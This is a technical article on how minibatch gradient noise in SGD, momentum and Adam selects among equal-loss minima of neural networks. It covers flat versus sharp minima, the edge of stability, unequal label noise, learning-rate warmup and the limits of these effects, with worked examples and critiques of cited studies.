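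One could test this explanation by tracking M₁ as well as G. If the covariances don't commute, the hidden units should keep rotating in a consistent direction after the loss levels off, at a rate per step proportional to η²/S. If the covariances commute, this systematic rotation should stop once the noise balances.

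## Whether noise selects flat or sharp minima

A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. Many researchers hold that gradient noise leads SGD to flat minima, and that networks at flat minima do better on new data. Noise lowers the curvature when the learning rate is large enough to make training unstable, and when the weights can still move between separate valleys of the loss. But along a family of equal-loss minima, noise can lead to a solution much sharper than the flattest one.

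### The evidence for flat minima

The sharpness Tr H is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Other work measures sharpness by the largest eigenvalue, λ_max. GD is stable only if the learning rate is below 2/λ_max. No eigenvalue is negative at a minimum, so λ_max is at most Tr H.

The best-known evidence comes from Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six image and speech classifiers with the Adam optimizer, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training data. Calculating eigenvalues required too much computation, so they measured sharpness by searching a small box around each solution for the largest percentage rise in the loss. The rise was between 1% and 30% for small batches and between 200% and 930% for large ones. Training accuracy was similar, but test accuracy was 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points lower with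 large batches. They proposed that noise pushes the weights out of sharp basins and large batches have too little noise to do so. When they switched to large batches after only a few epochs with small ones, the solutions were still sharp.

Symmetries complicate the link between flatness and performance. Moving a distance λ along a symmetric family changes the sharpness to

Tr H(θ_λ) = Σᵢ e^{−2λμᵢ} nᵢᵀHnᵢ,

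where nᵢ and μᵢ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the generator A. If the loss curves at all in a direction with μᵢ ≠ 0, the sharpness grows without limit at one end of the family, as Xu and colleagues prove. In the two-weight network it is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), yet both points compute the same function and make the same errors on new data.

### Small batches at large learning rates

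More recent evidence concerns the edge of stability, where λ_max hovers near 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) shows that λ_max rises steadily under full-batch GD until it reaches this regime, and that lowering the learning rate immediately restarts the rise.

With SGD, λ_max levels off below 2/η, and smaller batches give lower values. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) found that a quantity they call batch sharpness settles at 2/η for every batch size they tried. Batch sharpness is the curvature of a minibatch's loss along that minibatch's own gradient, averaged over minibatches. It is generally larger than λ_max, so when it settles at 2/η, λ_max stays below that value.

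Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain how noise lowers the plateau. Near the threshold, the weights oscillate along the steepest direction, and these oscillations push them towards lower curvature at a rate proportional to the squared amplitude. Meanwhile, descent on the loss raises the curvature. The two effects balance at a particular mean squared amplitude. Under GD, only instability can sustain the oscillations, so λ_max has to stay near 2/η. Under SGD, gradient noise supplies part of the amplitude, and the balance occurs at a lower λ_max. The predicted gap is

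ηβs/(4α),

where s is the variance of the minibatch gradient along the steepest direction, α is the rate at which descent raises the curvature, and β measures how strongly the oscillations lower it.

They tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. In a fully connected network, λ_max settled at 207.8 under GD and 190.8 with batches of 50; in a convolutional network, it settled at 202 and 131, respectively. The gap in the fully connected network shrank in proportion to the batch size to the power −1.27, close to the predicted −1. This is good evidence that noise lowers curvature when the learning rate is large enough for training to reach the edge of stability. The mechanism works only when training is nearly unstable, so it doesn't explain what noise does along a family of minima at small learning rates.

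### Why the quietest minimum can be sharp

Along such a family, the drift lowers the total gradient noise, TrΣ, and this can differ from lowering the sharpness. Take half the squared error as the loss, and suppose that the network has learned everything predictable about the targets. Let νⱼ be the label-noise variance in output j, independent across outputs, and let aⱼ = E‖∇fⱼ‖² be the mean squared gradient of output fⱼ with respect to the weights. At a minimum,

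Tr H = Σⱼ aⱼ and TrΣ = Σⱼ νⱼaⱼ.

Sharpness depends equally on every output's sensitivity to the weights, whereas gradient noise depends on each output's sensitivity in proportion to its label noise νⱼ. If all the νⱼ are equal, or there is only one output, sharpness and gradient noise are proportional, so the flattest minimum also has the least gradient noise. If the νⱼ differ, SGD can reduce the total gradient noise by making the outputs with noisy labels less sensitive, even if those with clean labels become much more sensitive.

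In general, Tr Σ lies between Tr H times the smallest eigenvalue of the label-noise covariance Σ_ε and Tr H times the largest. Xu and colleagues print this inequality with the two quantities swapped. When the eigenvalues are far apart, a bound on the noise constrains the sharpness only loosely.

In a simple example, a two-layer linear network has two outputs and two independent inputs with unit variance. The target is the identity plus label noise, with variance 1 in the first output and 100 in the second. The condition for the quietest minimum gives a first layer that multiplies the two directions by 0.375 and 1.186, and a second layer that divides them by the same numbers. The table compares this solution with the flattest one, in which both layers are the identity.

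| Solution | a₁ (clean output) | a₂ (noisy output) | Sharpness a₁ + a₂ | Gradient noise a₁ + 100a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity layers | 4 | 4 | 8 | 404 |
| Quietest minimum | 15.8 | 2.97 | 18.7 | 312.7 |

The minimum with the least gradient noise has 23 percent less noise than the minimum with identity layers, but it is sharper. Its largest Hessian eigenvalue is 8.5 instead of 2, so gradient descent is stable there only at learning rates below 0.24, compared with 1 for identity layers.

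### The sharpness formula for deep linear networks

Xu and colleagues derive the sharpness of the quietest minimum for a linear network with any number of layers m. Let V be the target matrix, Σ_x the input covariance and d_y the number of outputs, and define

Z = (Σ_ε^½ V Σ_x Vᵀ Σ_ε^½)^½.

The sharpness is then

Tr H = (m − 1)(Tr Z)^{(m−2)/m} (TrΣ_ε TrΣ_x)^{1/m} Tr[Σ_ε⁻¹Z] + d_y (Tr Z)^{2(m−1)/m} (TrΣ_x)^{1/m} (TrΣ_ε)^{−(m−1)/m}.

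In the example, Z is diagonal with entries 1 and 10. The first term is √202 × 1.1 = 15.6 and the second is 22√2/√101 = 3.1, for a total of 18.7.

The flattest global minimum has sharpness

m(Tr Ŝ)^{2(m−1)/m} (d_y TrΣ_x)^{1/m},

where Ŝ contains the singular values of VΣ_x^½. For the identity in d dimensions with unit-variance inputs, this is md², or 8 in the example. The minimum does not depend on the label noise. If Σ_ε is any multiple of the identity matrix, the two formulas agree, so SGD should reach the flattest minimum however strong the noise is.

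When the noise is unequal, the sharpness depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_ε. If V and both covariances have full rank, the sharpness lies between c₁m√κ and c₂mκ, where c₁ and c₂ depend on the target, the inputs and the dimensions. In the two-output example, the sharpness grows as √κ. Raising the second noise variance from 100 to 10,000 raises the sharpness from 18.7 to about 146.

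Depth has little effect on the relative increase. With noise variances of 1 and 100, the quietest minimum is 2.3 times as sharp as the flattest one for two layers, and the ratio approaches 3.0 for very deep networks. (The paper's approximation gives a ratio of 10, because it takes the minimum for two outputs to be m instead of 4m.)

The formula also explains why sharpness can rise or fall during training. The starting weights determine the initial sharpness, but not the sharpness at the minimum with the least gradient noise. In one experiment, deep linear networks with very different initial sharpness all converged to the predicted value, so training flattened some and sharpened others. A change in sharpness during training therefore doesn't show whether noise favours flat or sharp minima. Determining that requires comparing the final sharpness with the lowest sharpness possible for the same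 task.

In an earlier experiment, Ziyin and colleagues varied the input covariance of a two-layer linear network and found that SGD reached sharper solutions on some data than on others. They concluded that SGD and sharpness have no causal relationship. But the label noise was isotropic, so under the later formula SGD should have reached the flattest minimum each time, and the sharpness of that minimum varied with the data.

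These formulas describe the minimum of the entropic loss, which SGD doesn't always reach, as the identity experiments showed.

### Unequal label noise in nonlinear networks

Xu and colleagues compared equal and unequal label noise in several nonlinear networks. In most of these tests, a small student network learned from the outputs of a larger random teacher network, with noise added to those outputs. The students were a two-layer ReLU network, a recurrent network, and a small transformer with two attention heads. For the transformer, equal noise had a standard deviation of 4 in all eight outputs, while unequal noise had a standard deviation of 4 in one output and 0.04 in the other seven.

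Unequal noise led to a sharper solution in every architecture. Sharpness relative to the equal-noise case grew with the condition number, for both squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It levelled off at high condition numbers, which the researchers attribute to the very long training times needed to reach the sharpest solutions.

A two-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST gave the same result, but this comparison isolates the effect of noise covariance less cleanly. The noise passed through a softmax before becoming a training target, so changing its covariance also changed the average target, which can affect the sharpness the task requires.

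Noise-driven sharpening needs minibatch noise. In a deep linear network with unequal label noise, it stopped when Xu and colleagues switched from SGD to full-batch GD. This separates it from the sharpening that leads GD to the edge of stability. Under GD, curvature rises because the path of decreasing loss leads through steeper regions, and it stops rising at about 2/η. Noise-driven sharpening can continue after the loss has levelled off, and it occurs at learning rates far too small for instability. It also depends on the covariance of the label noise, which has no effect on gradient flow with squared error because the average gradient depends on the average target for each input but not on how the labels vary around it.

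Ordinary SGD can't settle at the minimum with the least gradient noise if λ_max there is above 2/η. Xu and colleagues suggest that very large learning rates may suppress noise-driven sharpening, but their theory doesn't cover learning rates that large.

They also suggest that unequal noise contributes to sharpening in language models. The next word is easier to predict in some contexts than in others, and common function words are more predictable than nouns and verbs. Their transformer experiments used synthetic data, so this remains a hypothesis.

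### Learning-rate warmup

Many training runs begin with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises gradually to its full value. Starting at the full value can make training diverge. Ziyin and colleagues proposed in 2024 that gradient noise during the warmup moves the weights to a flatter part of the loss landscape, where the full learning rate is stable.

Their argument compares the sharpness at the start of training with its value at the noise equilibrium. Take a two-layer linear network with 100 inputs, 10 hidden units and 100 outputs, with unit-variance inputs, isotropic label noise and a target whose ten singular values all equal 1. Under Kaiming initialization, a common scheme that sets the variance of each weight according to the number of inputs to its layer, the expected sharpness is 11,000. At equilibrium it is 2,000. Xavier initialization, which also takes the number of outputs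 into account, starts at about 3,600, so the sharpness falls much less. (Ziyin and colleagues use half the usual Xavier variance, which gives about 1,800 and a slight rise.)

This was tested on a linear network with one hidden unit. From a Kaiming initialization, SGD diverged at a learning rate of 0.008. After 5,000 steps at 0.001, it was stable at 0.008. SGD had lowered the sharpness to the same value it reached from a Xavier initialization, while GD changed the sharpness little.

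The experiment shows that noise can make a larger learning rate usable, but it doesn't show that this is why warmup helps in large networks. Noise drift is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so it is weakest at the start of a warmup. If the rate rises linearly from zero, the squared learning rate summed over the warmup is a third of what it would be over the same number of steps at the full rate.

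Warmup can also help without gradient noise. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, assume that the curvature is at most a linear function of how far the loss is above its minimum. As the loss falls, this limit on the curvature falls too, so larger steps become safe. They found that common architectures satisfy this condition early in training. In their experiments on language and vision models, a schedule based on the condition matched a tuned linear warmup.

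Another account relies on noise but not on symmetry. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) considers one steep and one nearly flat direction, with all the initial error in the steep one. Minibatch sampling transfers some of this error to the flat direction, where it takes much longer to remove. For each unit of error removed from the steep direction, the amount transferred is proportional to

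a/(2 − (1 + 2/B)a),

where B is the batch size and a is the learning rate times the steep curvature. With batches of 8, lowering a from 1 to 0.1 reduces the transfer by a factor of 25. Warmup therefore slows progress at first but leaves less error in the flat direction. Without sampling noise, no error transfers, and warmup in this example is worse at every training length.

### Moving between valleys

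Keskar and colleagues' explanation is that noise pushes the weights out of sharp basins, so it concerns separate valleys rather than points in one family of minima. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested this idea by training a network on MNIST with SGD, saving its weights at many times during training, and continuing from each saved set with full-batch GD. Without minibatch noise, each continuation should descend into the valley that the weights occupied when it began.

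Later starting points led to flatter solutions with lower test loss. To check whether two continuations had reached the same valley, the researchers compared the test images that each network misclassified. The sets of errors differed substantially for early starting points, but were all similar for starting points after a certain time, which the researchers call the freezing time. Freezing usually happened by the time the network first classified every training image correctly.

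They then varied the learning rate η from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size B from 10 to 500, with 20 runs at each setting. The freezing time, measured as the number of steps times the learning rate, increased with η/B. Runs with stronger noise also ended farther apart and, on average, at flatter solutions. Test accuracy varied only slightly, so the experiment gives more evidence about flatness than about performance on new data.

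A two-valley model explains why noise could have this effect. The valleys are equally deep but one is flatter, and the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian. The sharp valley is therefore noisier and easier to leave. Let Δ be the overall noise strength, b the height of the barrier between the valleys, and f₁ and f₂ the widths of the flat and sharp valleys, defined so that the curvature is 2/f. While the weights can still cross, the odds of being in the flat valley are roughly proportional to

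exp(b(f₁ − f₂)/(2Δ)).

At a fixed stage of training, stronger noise weakens the preference for the flat valley. Doubling Δ takes the square root of the exponential factor, reducing a factor of 100 to 10, for example. However, as training proceeds, the valleys become flatter and the barrier between them rises until crossings stop. Stronger noise keeps crossings possible for longer, so the choice becomes final later, when the preference for the flat valley is stronger. In simulations of the model, this delay outweighed the weaker preference at each stage, and stronger noise made the flat valley more likely. Unlike the edge of stability, this mechanism doesn't require either valley to become unstable.

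### Choosing a valley and choosing a point within it

When noise moves the weights along a family of minima related by symmetry, the sharpness changes but the function doesn't, so the errors on new data stay the same. Moving to another valley usually changes the function. Noise can also change the function without crossing a barrier, by moving the weights along flat directions that don't come from symmetries, as in sparse regression.

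Crossings between valleys are random and become exponentially rarer as the barrier gets higher, so they mostly occur early in training. Drift along a family of equal-loss minima needs no crossing and continues until the noise balances, which takes on the order of 1/η² steps for learning rate η. A network can therefore settle into a flat valley early and then drift towards a sharper point within it if its label noise is unequal.

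This makes flatness harder to interpret in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Starting GD from a later point in the SGD run gives SGD more time to cross into flatter valleys, but also gives the noise more time to rescale the layers within a valley. GD with small steps largely preserves that rescaling, so both effects can appear in the final flatness. The curvature of the cross-entropy loss also falls as a network becomes more confident in correct answers. Comparing misclassified images avoids these problems, because neither rescaling the layers nor making every prediction more confident changes which images the network gets wrong.

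The errors show that the function changed, but not that the weights crossed a barrier. Yang and colleagues found barriers along the paths they tested between the endpoints of separate runs, but other paths could avoid those barriers. Even reordering a network's hidden neurons can put a barrier on the straight line between two weight settings that compute the same function.

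## Nonlinear networks, and conditions under which the selection fails

The exact solutions for products of matrices rely on a symmetry that disappears with an activation between the layers. In experiments, SGD still often comes close to the predicted balance in nonlinear networks, though some of these results have simpler explanations. The mechanism also requires gradient noise that persists long enough, and much of the derivation applies only to plain SGD. Ordinary training often doesn't meet these conditions.

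### Hidden representations in nonlinear networks

Ziyin and colleagues trained a two-layer tanh network with SGD or GD for 10,000 steps to reproduce 40 independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance. The label noise had variance 5 in the first output and 1 in the other 39.

Since tanh(s) ≈ s for small s, the network resembles a linear one when its hidden units receive small inputs. At the noise equilibrium of a linear network, WΣ̄_xWᵀ = UᵀΣ̄_εU, so the covariance of the hidden units' inputs matches that of the error signals the units receive, up to scale. When plotted as images, the two matrices looked alike under SGD but clearly different under GD.

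They show the agreement visually and give no numerical measure of it. Linear theory also predicts that the first layer amplifies the noisy direction 5^¼ (about 1.5) times as much as the other directions. Comparing the two matrices with each other doesn't test this factor.

The matrices also matched under SGD when the activation was ReLU, leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero) or swish, a smooth relative of ReLU. For ReLU and leaky ReLU, part of the match follows from an exact rescaling symmetry of each neuron, which fixes the diagonal entries of the matrices. If the inputs are symmetric around zero and independent of the errors, these entries satisfy the same condition as in a linear network. The off-diagonal entries compare different neurons, and no continuous symmetry of a ReLU network constrains them, so their agreement is more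 surprising.

### Balanced gradients

In a ReLU network without biases, the rescaling symmetry applies to whole layers as well as single neurons. Without weight decay, the mean squared minibatch gradient at a minimum of the entropic loss must therefore be the same for every layer, and the same for each neuron's incoming weights as for its outgoing weights.

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang measured these differences during training. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on MNIST digits, with targets from a random ReLU "teacher" network plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Training ran for 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 200. The imbalances between layers and within neurons fell together with the total squared gradient, but were unrelated to the loss. Both imbalances also approached zero in four-layer linear and ReLU networks with hidden layers of 256, 128 and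 64 units, as did the corresponding matrix imbalance in a simplified attention network.

These results agree with the theory, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. The imbalance is the absolute difference between two squared gradients, so it can't exceed their sum. When all the gradients shrink, the imbalance shrinks too, even if one layer's gradient remains twice as large as another's. The ratio of the squared gradients would be a better measure.

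The drift rate gives another reason for caution. Suppose that a neuron is active on half the examples and the errors consist only of label noise with variance ν. The time the noise needs to remove most of the imbalance is then roughly

S/(2νη² E‖x‖²) steps.

With the settings of the two-layer experiment, this is between 30,000 and 300,000 steps, depending on how the pixels are scaled. The run lasted only 10,000 steps, so most of the fall must have come from the larger errors early in training or from the general decline of the gradients.

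### Different networks with matching representations

Separately trained networks often represent their inputs in similar ways. The Platonic representation hypothesis is that these representations become more similar as models improve. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang prove a version of this hypothesis for deep linear networks at the global minimum of the entropic loss without weight decay.

Let h(x) be a hidden layer's activations for the input x. Inserting the noise equilibrium for deep linear networks gives

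h(x)ᵀh(x′) ∝ (Vx)ᵀ Σ_ε^½ Z⁻¹ Σ_ε^½ (Vx′),

where Z = (Σ_ε^½VΣ_xVᵀΣ_ε^½)^½, as in the formula for sharpness, and is invertible. The input appears only through Vx, the best prediction of the target. Any invertible linear change of the input leaves this prediction the same, so two networks that receive differently transformed inputs learn the same representation, up to rotation and scale. The inner layers only rotate and rescale, so this holds for every pair of hidden layers.

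Weight decay alone doesn't have this effect. Suppose two networks learn to reproduce the same two independent signals with equal label noise, but in the second network's input the first signal is multiplied by ten. Gradient noise makes the second network's first layer undo the factor of ten. With weak weight decay and no noise, the first layer of a two-layer network undoes only part of it, and the first signal remains √10 times too large in the hidden layer.

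To test alignment, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang trained pairs of six-layer networks on MNIST, with 128 units per hidden layer and either linear or tanh activations. One network in each pair received images multiplied by a random matrix. For every pair of layers, they compared the inner products h(x)ᵀh(x′) across test images. They report that the representations became perfectly aligned with each other but aligned much more weakly with the raw images.

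These networks used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001 for five epochs, but the theorem assumes that all weights have the same learning rate. Smaller two-layer tests with both SGD and Adam showed that strong weight decay removed the alignment, as predicted. Batch size had no effect. The equilibrium doesn't depend on batch size, but under SGD the drift speed does, so either every run had enough time to reach equilibrium or something else caused the alignment. The researchers also found positive alignment between pretrained vision transformers of different sizes, but didn't vary the gradient noise in those models.

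### Networks that fit every example

Once a network fits every training example exactly, the gradient noise is zero and the selection stops wherever the weights happen to be.

Noise can still move the weights before the fit is complete, but usually not far. For example, when the two-weight network is trained without label noise from (2, 0), with η = 0.01, batches of one example and Gaussian inputs, SGD lowers u² − w² by only about 0.8 percent before the errors vanish. With label noise, u² − w² keeps falling as long as training continues.

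This can also happen with noisy labels when a finite dataset is reused, because the network can memorize the noise. A linear model with d_x inputs and N examples has an average training error of ν(1 − d_x/N) per output. With 40 inputs and 400 examples, the drift is therefore about 90 percent as fast as with fresh data. With 40 examples or fewer, the drift stops once the model fits them all.

Ziyin and colleagues consider exact fits irrelevant to large language models because the available text far exceeds the size of the models. Their argument is good when training passes over the data once, but weaker for fine-tuning on small datasets and for repeated training on scarce data.

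### Minima where SGD gets stuck

Gradient noise can also vanish at a minimum that doesn't fit every example. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* shows how in a series of small experiments with models that compute p(θ)x, where p is a polynomial in one or two weights, and learn from data with label noise. The gradient on each example is proportional to ∇p, so if ∇p is zero at a minimum, every example's gradient is zero there, however noisy its label.

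In one experiment, the loss rose quadratically on both sides of a valley. Noise pushed the weights across the valley, and they zigzagged along it to its flattest point. The weights move the same way in the two-weight network with a pure-noise target, where they drift along an axis to the origin. In another experiment, the loss was flatter than quadratic in every direction at the valley floor. The weights stopped partway along the valley, although no barrier separated them from the flattest point.

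Gradient noise can fail to select among minima, as it does in a network that computes u²wx. If the target is pure noise, every point with u = 0 is a minimum. Each step multiplies u by a random factor close to one, and these factors gradually shrink u to zero. The steps in w are proportional to u², so w also stops changing. Rescaling u and w is an exact symmetry of this network, but the gradient noise is zero everywhere on the line u = 0, so every point on the line is an equilibrium.

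The experiments use one or two weights, far fewer than a real network. They also rely on gradient noise being proportional to curvature near a minimum, which the post derives for models that are linear in their input. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) reports that noise grows faster than curvature, which would mean even less noise in the flattest directions.

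### Short runs and falling learning rates

Training can also end before the noise balances. When the learning rate changes during training, the total drift depends on the sum of the squared learning rates over all steps, divided by the batch size.

A common schedule lowers the learning rate to zero along half a cosine wave. The sum of the squared learning rates over such a run is three eighths of what it would be if the rate stayed at its peak, and 92 percent of it accumulates in the first half. If the network is still learning late in training, its noise equilibrium can keep shifting after the weights have almost stopped moving toward it.

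Some schedules never allow the weights to reach equilibrium. Classical convergence proofs for SGD require the learning rates to have an infinite sum but their squares to have a finite one. The first condition lets SGD travel any distance to a minimum, and the second makes the noise die out. In the two-weight network at its minima, however, the noise multiplies u² − w² on average by about

exp(−(4/S) Σ η_t²),

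where the sum runs over all steps t. If this sum is finite, some of the initial imbalance remains however long training lasts.

With weight decay, lowering the learning rate also shifts the equilibrium towards equal norms. The weights may not have time to reach the new equilibrium, because a lower learning rate slows the effect of weight decay too.

### Approximate symmetry

Suppose that the loss is ℓ₁ + ζℓ₂, where ℓ₁ has the symmetry, ℓ₂ doesn't, and ζ sets the strength of the second part. If ℓ₂ is the same for every example, it adds no noise, but its gradient changes C directly:

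dC/dt = −ζ∇ℓ₂ · Aθ + σ²Tr[ΣA]

The drift stops where the two terms cancel. Weight decay is the special case ζℓ₂ = γ‖θ‖², which gives back 4γC = σ²Tr[ΣA].

When ζ is large compared with σ², the weights settle near a minimum θ* of the full loss. Let δ be their displacement from θ*. To first order, the gradient of ℓ₂ there is H₂δ, where H₂ is the Hessian of ℓ₂, so ζδᵀH₂Aθ* = σ²Tr[ΣA]. If δ lies along an eigenvector of H₂ with eigenvalue h, the shift in C is

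δ · Aθ* = σ²Tr[ΣA]/(ζh).

The shift is proportional to the noise strength and largest in directions where ℓ₂ is nearly flat. When ζ is small, the weights instead settle near the noise equilibrium, with a correction proportional to ζ.

The two-weight network shows what happens in between. Let λ = ½ ln(u/w) be the position along the hyperbola, and add a penalty ½ζ(λ − ln 2)², which favours the point (2, ½). The noise favours (1, 1). With η = 0.01 and S = 1, the weights settle approximately at the following points:

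| Strength of the penalty ζ | u | w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.87 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The endpoint depends only on the ratio of ζ to σ², so lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 at ζ = 0.1 moves it from the second row to the first. When a symmetry is only approximate, the learning rate and batch size therefore affect which solution SGD reaches as well as how long it takes.

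The formula applies only roughly to tanh networks. How far they depart from linearity varies between examples, so individual gradients are no longer exactly perpendicular to Aθ. C then changes randomly at first order as well as drifting steadily.

### Momentum

SGD with momentum replaces the current gradient by a running sum, g_t + βg_{t−1} + β²g_{t−2} + …, where β is often 0.9. Each old gradient was perpendicular to Aθ when SGD computed it, but the weights have moved since. This adds a first-order contribution to the change in C. Together with the usual second-order term, it gives an average change at a minimum of

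η²Tr[ΣA]/(2S(1 − β)²) per step,

provided that η is small. This is the drift of plain SGD with learning rate η/(1 − β). Momentum therefore leaves the equilibrium where it is and changes only the speed. With β = 0.9 and η = 0.001, the half-life of the imbalance in the two-weight network falls from 173,000 steps to roughly 1,700.

The penalty account gives the same result. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, averaged over all orders of the examples in an epoch and found that the memory in momentum adds the term

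ηβ/(2(1 − β)(1 + β)) · TrΣ/S

to the loss. Along a symmetric family, this term supplies a fraction 2β/(1 + β) of the drift, or 95 percent at β = 0.9. The second-order effect of each step supplies the rest.

### Adam

Adam changes the direction of each step as well as the speed, because it divides each weight's step by √v, where v is a running average of that weight's squared gradients. The resulting step is generally not perpendicular to Aθ, so Adam doesn't conserve C even without noise.

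In the two-weight network, this division can remove the selection entirely. Sign descent, for example, moves every weight by exactly η in the direction that lowers the minibatch loss. When u and w are both positive, their gradients −2exw and −2exu have the same sign, so both weights change by the same amount at each step, and u − w stays constant however noisy the labels are. Starting from (2, ½), SGD drifts to (1, 1), while sign descent keeps fluctuating around (2, ½).

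Adam behaves differently if v averages over a much longer time than the weights take to cross the valley. With v held fixed while the weights fluctuate across the valley, the limiting equation gives an average change in u − w of −½η²(u − w) per step. The difference then halves about every 1.4/η² steps, or 1.4 million steps at a learning rate of 0.001. This rate doesn't depend on the label noise or the batch size, because dividing by √v cancels both.

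*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* proves a general result for this slow-averaging regime. Under label noise where Σ is proportional to the Hessian H, SGD lowers the sum of H's diagonal entries, while Adam lowers the sum of their square roots. In the two-weight network, the sum of square roots is proportional to |u| + |w|, which is also smallest at equal weights.

In sparse regression, SGD minimizes the sum of the |βⱼ|, and Adam the sum of the √|βⱼ|. Splitting a coefficient of 1 into four coefficients of ¼ leaves the first sum at 1 but doubles the second, so Adam is more strongly biased toward sparse solutions. In the paper's experiments, Adam recovered the sparse coefficients from less data than SGD. It had no such advantage in deep matrix factorization, where the goal is low rank.

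The theorem requires 1 − β₂ to shrink in proportion to η², where β₂ sets roughly how many steps v averages over. Language-model training often uses β₂ = 0.95, which averages over only about 20 steps. The result may not describe those models, since shorter averaging can weaken the drift, as in sign descent.

Cattaneo and Shigida cover constant values of β₂, but over a shorter period of training. With large batches, they find that Adam's memory pushes the weights towards sharper regions, and that a larger β₂ strengthens this push. With small batches, minibatch noise reverses the effect of β₂. Small language-model experiments and a larger pretraining run supported these predictions qualitatively. Their approximation holds for about 1/η steps, but motion along a family takes about 1/η² steps, so the approximation doesn't determine where Adam ends up.

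Rotating the hidden units also affects training under Adam, but not under GD. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function because their query and key weights differed only by such a rotation. The copies remained equivalent under GD but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56 percent.

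Singh then tested which solutions nine optimizers find when many fit the data equally well. The task was to recover a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it. GD, Muon and two other methods that treat all rotations alike had recovery errors of at most 0.313. Adam and four other methods that rescale each weight separately had errors of at least 0.337, and Adam's was about 0.57. Replacing Adam's separate scales with a shared one gradually lowered its error to 0.20. The grouping has exceptions. For example, sign descent with momentum, one of the five, recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate fell slowly enough.

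The measurements in this task contain no noise and the models fit them exactly, so noise drift can't explain the difference. An optimizer can therefore favour particular equal-loss solutions without gradient noise. Noise may still matter for some of these methods, since *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) reports that small-batch noise restores Muon's bias towards simple solutions.

SGD's attraction to simpler subnetworks, in which neurons become identical or inactive, may carry over to Adam more easily. Ramachandran and Sra give sufficient conditions for noise to trap Adam and AdamW near such subnetworks, and measure these conditions in a transformer trained on modular arithmetic. With AdamW, weight decay also drives neurons to merge.

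### Whether the noise matters in practice

Some researchers doubt that gradient noise matters much in practice. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained modern image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradients and explicit regularization. These networks performed about as well as a strong SGD baseline, so gradient noise is not necessary for good test accuracy on this task.

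The researchers had to replace the noise with what *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* describes as a penalty on the gradient norm, so the experiment doesn't show that noise has no effect. Such a penalty selects the same point along a symmetric family as SGD does if it applies to minibatch gradients, but it selects no point if it applies only to the full-batch gradient.

*Beyond Implicit Bias* (2023) makes a broader claim about online learning, where every step uses new data. It proposes that SGD takes noisy steps along a "golden path" that GD would follow smoothly. When the researchers reduced the noise in a high-noise run, its loss curve quickly joined that of a low-noise run. Networks trained with different amounts of noise also learned similar functions. The paper concludes that the benefits of batch size in online learning are purely computational. Corlouer and colleagues state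 the hypothesis as a bound, under which GD's loss on new data is never higher than SGD's when both start from the same point.

These experiments measure losses and the functions the networks compute, which are the same for all weight settings related by a symmetry. Two runs could match on both and still divide the function between their layers very differently. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether noise selects one equal-loss setting of the weights over another.

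With unlimited data and squared error, every global minimum computes the same function, the average target for each input, provided that the network can represent it. Noise can then select only among different weights for that function, which doesn't change the network's predictions. With limited data, as in sparse regression, noise can also select among functions. Corlouer and colleagues cite work by Pesme and colleagues and by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which noise leads to sparser solutions, which shows that the effect can occur outside online learning.

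Noise could affect a model's later performance through the weights it selects, without visibly changing the pretraining loss. Cattaneo and Shigida cite recent evidence that sharpness during pretraining is related to how much a model degrades when its weights are stored at lower precision, and to how much it forgets in further training. This holds even for models that see their data only once. But the loss curves in *Beyond Implicit Bias* quickly came to agree, which suggests that differences in the weights had little effect on further learning in those runs.

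A direct test would start several runs from the same unbalanced weights, vary only the batch size, and compare the loss and the balance of noise between layers. If the losses match but the balance differs, noise has selected different weights for nearly the same function.
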